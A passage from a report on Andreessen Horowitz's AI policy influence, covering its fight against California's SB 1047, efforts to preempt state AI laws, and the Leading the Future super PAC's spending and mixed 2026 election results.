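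Some of their other examples are weaker. The July wording on shutdown was loose enough to explain a16z's reading, though that reading was probably mistaken. They also faulted the firm for not mentioning that liability applied only to people who lie to the government, but only criminal liability was limited in that way. a16z did not respond to their article. In its earlier letter to Wiener, it had rejected the charge of fearmongering and said it was raising its concerns in good faith.

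### Who stopped the bill?

a16z was a late and loud opponent, but far from the only one. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, was already fighting the bill in early April, and argued that AI safety was a federal matter. Two technology trade groups had joined it by June. One of them repeated the prison argument in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Wiener wrote that a16z became involved later in the process.

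Hashim and Lovely traced how arguments spread from one opponent to the next. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open source, without disclosing that a16z had invested in her company. Several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and those members, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the same members.

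This suggests that a16z's arguments reached people whom Newsom would take seriously, but these opponents also had their own reasons. Lofgren objected that the bill addressed hypothetical dangers and neglected deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs, which is not a16z's view. Wiener (2024) replied to her by listing nine other California bills on such problems and noting that some of the same technology companies opposed those too.

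The bill's opponents got concessions. Tech Policy Press attributes the August amendments to engagement with industry, and several match complaints in a16z's letter, though other companies and open source developers had also asked for changes. The state legislature still passed the bill in late August, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate's vote on the final text, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. The Senate had first passed it by 32 to 1.

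Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His objection to which models it covered was nearly the reverse of a16z's. The firm had warned that the bill would cover small developers, while Newsom wrote in his veto message that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with a16z that the law should focus more on how people use AI, and criticized the bill for not considering whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he left room for a state law.

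The adviser a16z hired gave the firm access to Newsom, who would decide whether to sign the bill, but that doesn't prove the firm persuaded him. Pelosi and OpenAI also had influence with Newsom, and both publicly opposed the bill shortly before his decision.

### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*). Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

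Several of a16z's complaints about SB 1047 do not apply to the new bill. It did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a draft. That draft also added an annual revenue test, which separates startups from large companies more directly than training costs do. In September 2025, the committee reported that late changes had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By then, Anthropic supported the bill.

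SB 53 still conflicts with a16z's principle of regulating the use of AI rather than its development, because it places duties on developers before anyone has misused their models. It is also the kind of state law that a16z wants Congress to override.

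## How has a16z tried to override state AI laws, and what did its super PAC achieve?

Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to decide how companies may build AI models and to stop states from setting their own rules. By early December 2026, President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws, reportedly with the firm's help, but Congress had not passed a law overriding them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that the firm's founders helped finance, backed many winners in safe seats but lost the contested race on which it spent the most.

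### The case for one national rule

a16z's main argument is that large platforms can bear the burden of complying with different state laws, but startups may not be able to. In a paper on the roles of Congress and the states, the firm argued that a startup that has to adapt its product to a new state law must take engineers away from developing and selling it, and that a patchwork of such laws could "cripple Little Tech". In *Who Regulates AI?*, it counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year and complained that many dealt with how companies build models, not with harmful uses.

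Most bills never become law, though. By July 2026, three states had laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models: California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026) pointed out in *Congress Should Do Something* that their transparency rules are nearly identical. These rules apply to companies at the frontier, not to small startups. A small company is more likely to run into state rules about products, such as chatbots for children, and a16z would leave many of those to the states. Its remedy might therefore do little about the patchwork of rules that startups face.

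*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* sets out in nine points what the firm wants from Congress. It divides authority between Congress and the states as Perault described, and lets states police subjects including children's safety and mental health. For all but the less powerful models, developers would publish a short list of facts, such as who built the model, what period its training data covers and which languages it supports. A company could complete this list without mentioning safety, so the requirement is much weaker than those in California's SB 53.

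The roadmap treats large dangers more seriously than Andreessen did in 2023. The firm suggested that a federal office test models for their usefulness in biological or nuclear attacks and for "the ability to evade human control", which is close to the fear Andreessen had called a category error. But developers would have no duty to act on the results. a16z argued that AI adds no net hacking risk because it helps defenders as well as attackers. That holds only if defenders adopt it just as quickly, and in the same passage the firm complained that outdated rules keep banks from doing so.

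Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.24 million on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025 and $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to a profile of Marc Andreessen by the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence on government. These sums cover crypto and other subjects as well as AI. The profile also lists almost $1.8 million in payments to outside lobbyists from 2023 to 2025, which may already be part of the $6.24 million.

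### From Congress to the White House

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* that a16z and OpenAI had supported the idea. The Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. The moratorium would have spared general laws, such as those against fraud, but blocked state laws written specifically for AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. That went further than a16z's own principle, because a state AI law can regulate use as easily as development.

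House Republican leaders considered a second attempt in November, through the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly backed the effort, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, opposing curbs on state AI laws, The Daily Upside reported. The second attempt failed because members of both parties again opposed it, according to NOTUS.

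Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight them in court. One of the task force's grounds is that state laws burden interstate commerce, the argument a16z had made against SB 1047. The Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg's reporting that a16z helped shape the order and that a former White House official described McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, as having a veto over AI proposals. If so, the firm had much more influence inside the White House than in Congress. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade a judge or get Congress to act.

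### Federal controls on model releases

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. In practice the company had to withdraw it from the public. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime, imposed without due process. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. OpenAI, in which a16z has invested, also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

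Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argued in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that these controls discredit the founders' reasons for backing Trump. He cited their July 2024 podcast, in which Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had "confirmed" Trump's AI policy with him over dinner. Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that nobody could control. They also complained at length that Biden would not meet them. Masnick concluded that they had wanted access and power all along and had used policy as an excuse.

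He is right that a promise made over dinner was poor protection, but the rest of the charge is overstated. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office and later signed the order against state AI laws, and the founders had wanted both. AI was also only one of their three stated reasons for endorsing Trump.

Horowitz has a partial defense, because he said in the same podcast that government should regulate once something happens that needs it, and a model with unprecedented hacking skills might qualify. The controls are harder to reconcile with a16z's principle of regulating use, because officials restricted Fable 5 for what it could do instead of punishing somebody for misusing it.

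### A super PAC on the crypto model

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. Its backers included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. It supports candidates who favor a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls a euphemism for blocking state AI laws.

Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that a16z had helped to fund. Fairshake built up a very large fund, attacked a few prominent critics and backed friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and other politicians took note. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for both groups and a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, leads Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant.

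The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, which lets each group speak to its own side. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another ad promoted a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". The Gober ad did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A third affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that runs advocacy campaigns and does not have to disclose its donors.

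### Whose money?

Published figures for the network's funds differ widely because they measure different things.

| Kind of figure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Funding announced at launch | August 2025 | More than $100 million |
| Network's own total, including nonprofits | Second half of 2025 | $125 million |
| Super PAC's receipts in its election filing | Second half of 2025 | $50.3 million |
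| Network's own running total | To spring 2026 | More than $140 million |
| Super PAC's receipts in its election filing | First quarter of 2026 | $25 million |

By June 2026 the network's political committees had disclosed $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed's tracker. The other $65 million or so of the claimed $140 million does not appear in public filings. Some of it may have gone to the nonprofit, and some may have been promised but not yet paid.

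The disclosed money came from very few people. Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in 2025, which made up all but $300,000 of the super PAC's receipts that year. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the $25 million raised in early 2026 came entirely from a16z and its two founders, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) credits it to the founders themselves. That brings the founders' totals to $25 million each, together two thirds of everything the committees had disclosed by June. The Revolving Door Project lists $50 million from a16z on top of Andreessen's $25 million, but this probably counts the founders' gifts again.

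The network's spending is also hard to trace. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter election finance rules, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about both party arms. Each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending, over $10 million in total that year, to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations were registered on the same day, with mail centers as their addresses.

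Super PACs must report whom they pay. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argued that these corporations are shells that hide the real suppliers of ads and mailings. The center later guessed that the suppliers wanted to avoid being seen working against AI regulation, or for both parties at once. This is an allegation rather than a finding. The practice continued on a larger scale, and by late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

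### The Bores race

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first prominent target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others had narrowed it considerably. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so the June primary would effectively decide the winner.

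The network spent more than $8.1 million against him. A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that total spending in his favor, including by other groups, reached nearly $19 million.

Public First wants stronger AI safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026. According to Sledge, Anthropic has barred its money from going to elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed Bores. The nonprofit does not have to disclose which donors gave that money.

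Bores lost narrowly to fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future defeated its target but did not gain an ally, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The result doesn't prove that the attack ads beat Bores. Lasher was the favorite and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and more than twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him. The result doesn't prove that the attacks backfired, either. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had polled in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash carried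 him to within a few thousand votes of winning. But the $19 million of advertising in his favor could also explain much of that rise.

The attack may also have been meant to deter other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry will become a target. Nobody can measure that effect, because it would consist of bills that legislators decided not to write. The race does show that a candidate could support the RAISE Act and win, even with $8 million spent against one of its authors.

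### Easy wins and a costly loss

In its first primaries, in March, the network backed three Republicans for the House, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, with at least $500,000 each, and all three won. A spokesman called them future "champions for innovation", according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*. Two weeks later its candidate Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in Illinois, but 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries by the summer, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

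Such win rates mean little unless the races were close, because a super PAC can raise its rate by spending small amounts on candidates who would have won anyway. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, showed this with Fairshake's record in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Fairshake's spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It had spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost.

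The network's primary wins deserve somewhat more credit than that. In a safe seat, the primary often decides who wins, and a group that helps choose the nominee may gain a friendly member of Congress for many years. Gober was running for an open seat, where early advertising can matter. But Trump had endorsed one of the other March winners, and it is hard to tell what the network's $500,000 added.

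The network did worse in November. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, Stan reported. Its highest spending in a competitive race was for the South Carolina Senate seat, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout, who won her North Carolina primary in March, also lost, White (2026) noted in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. In March, Axios had described all three primary winners as all but certain to reach Congress.

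AI money was probably not the main reason for these defeats. According to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races. Still, Andrews thought data centers were a useful line of attack, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day.

Leading the Future judged its success by the number of allies it was gaining. In July its spokesman described a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions". After Bores lost, Vlasto did not claim credit and said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". But in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

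### Preemption after the midterms

In 2026 the most serious proposal to override state laws was a draft bill by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. Their Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. In return, frontier companies would have had to publish safety frameworks, report dangerous incidents and submit to independent audits under federal supervision. The draft followed a16z's distinction between regulating AI development and regulating its use, but it put far more duties on developers than the firm's roadmap did. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but opposed it as written because courts might read its ban on state laws too broadly.

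The Democratic victory makes a broad ban less likely, especially since two attempts failed under Republican control. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that by early December Trahan had also put forward the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would leave stronger state laws in place.

Some of the firm's allies now support some state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a law the company once fought. In Illinois, Leading the Future's nonprofit supported the state's new AI safety bill, while another group backed by a16z criticized it. A journalist at Puck suggested that a16z was hedging its bets.
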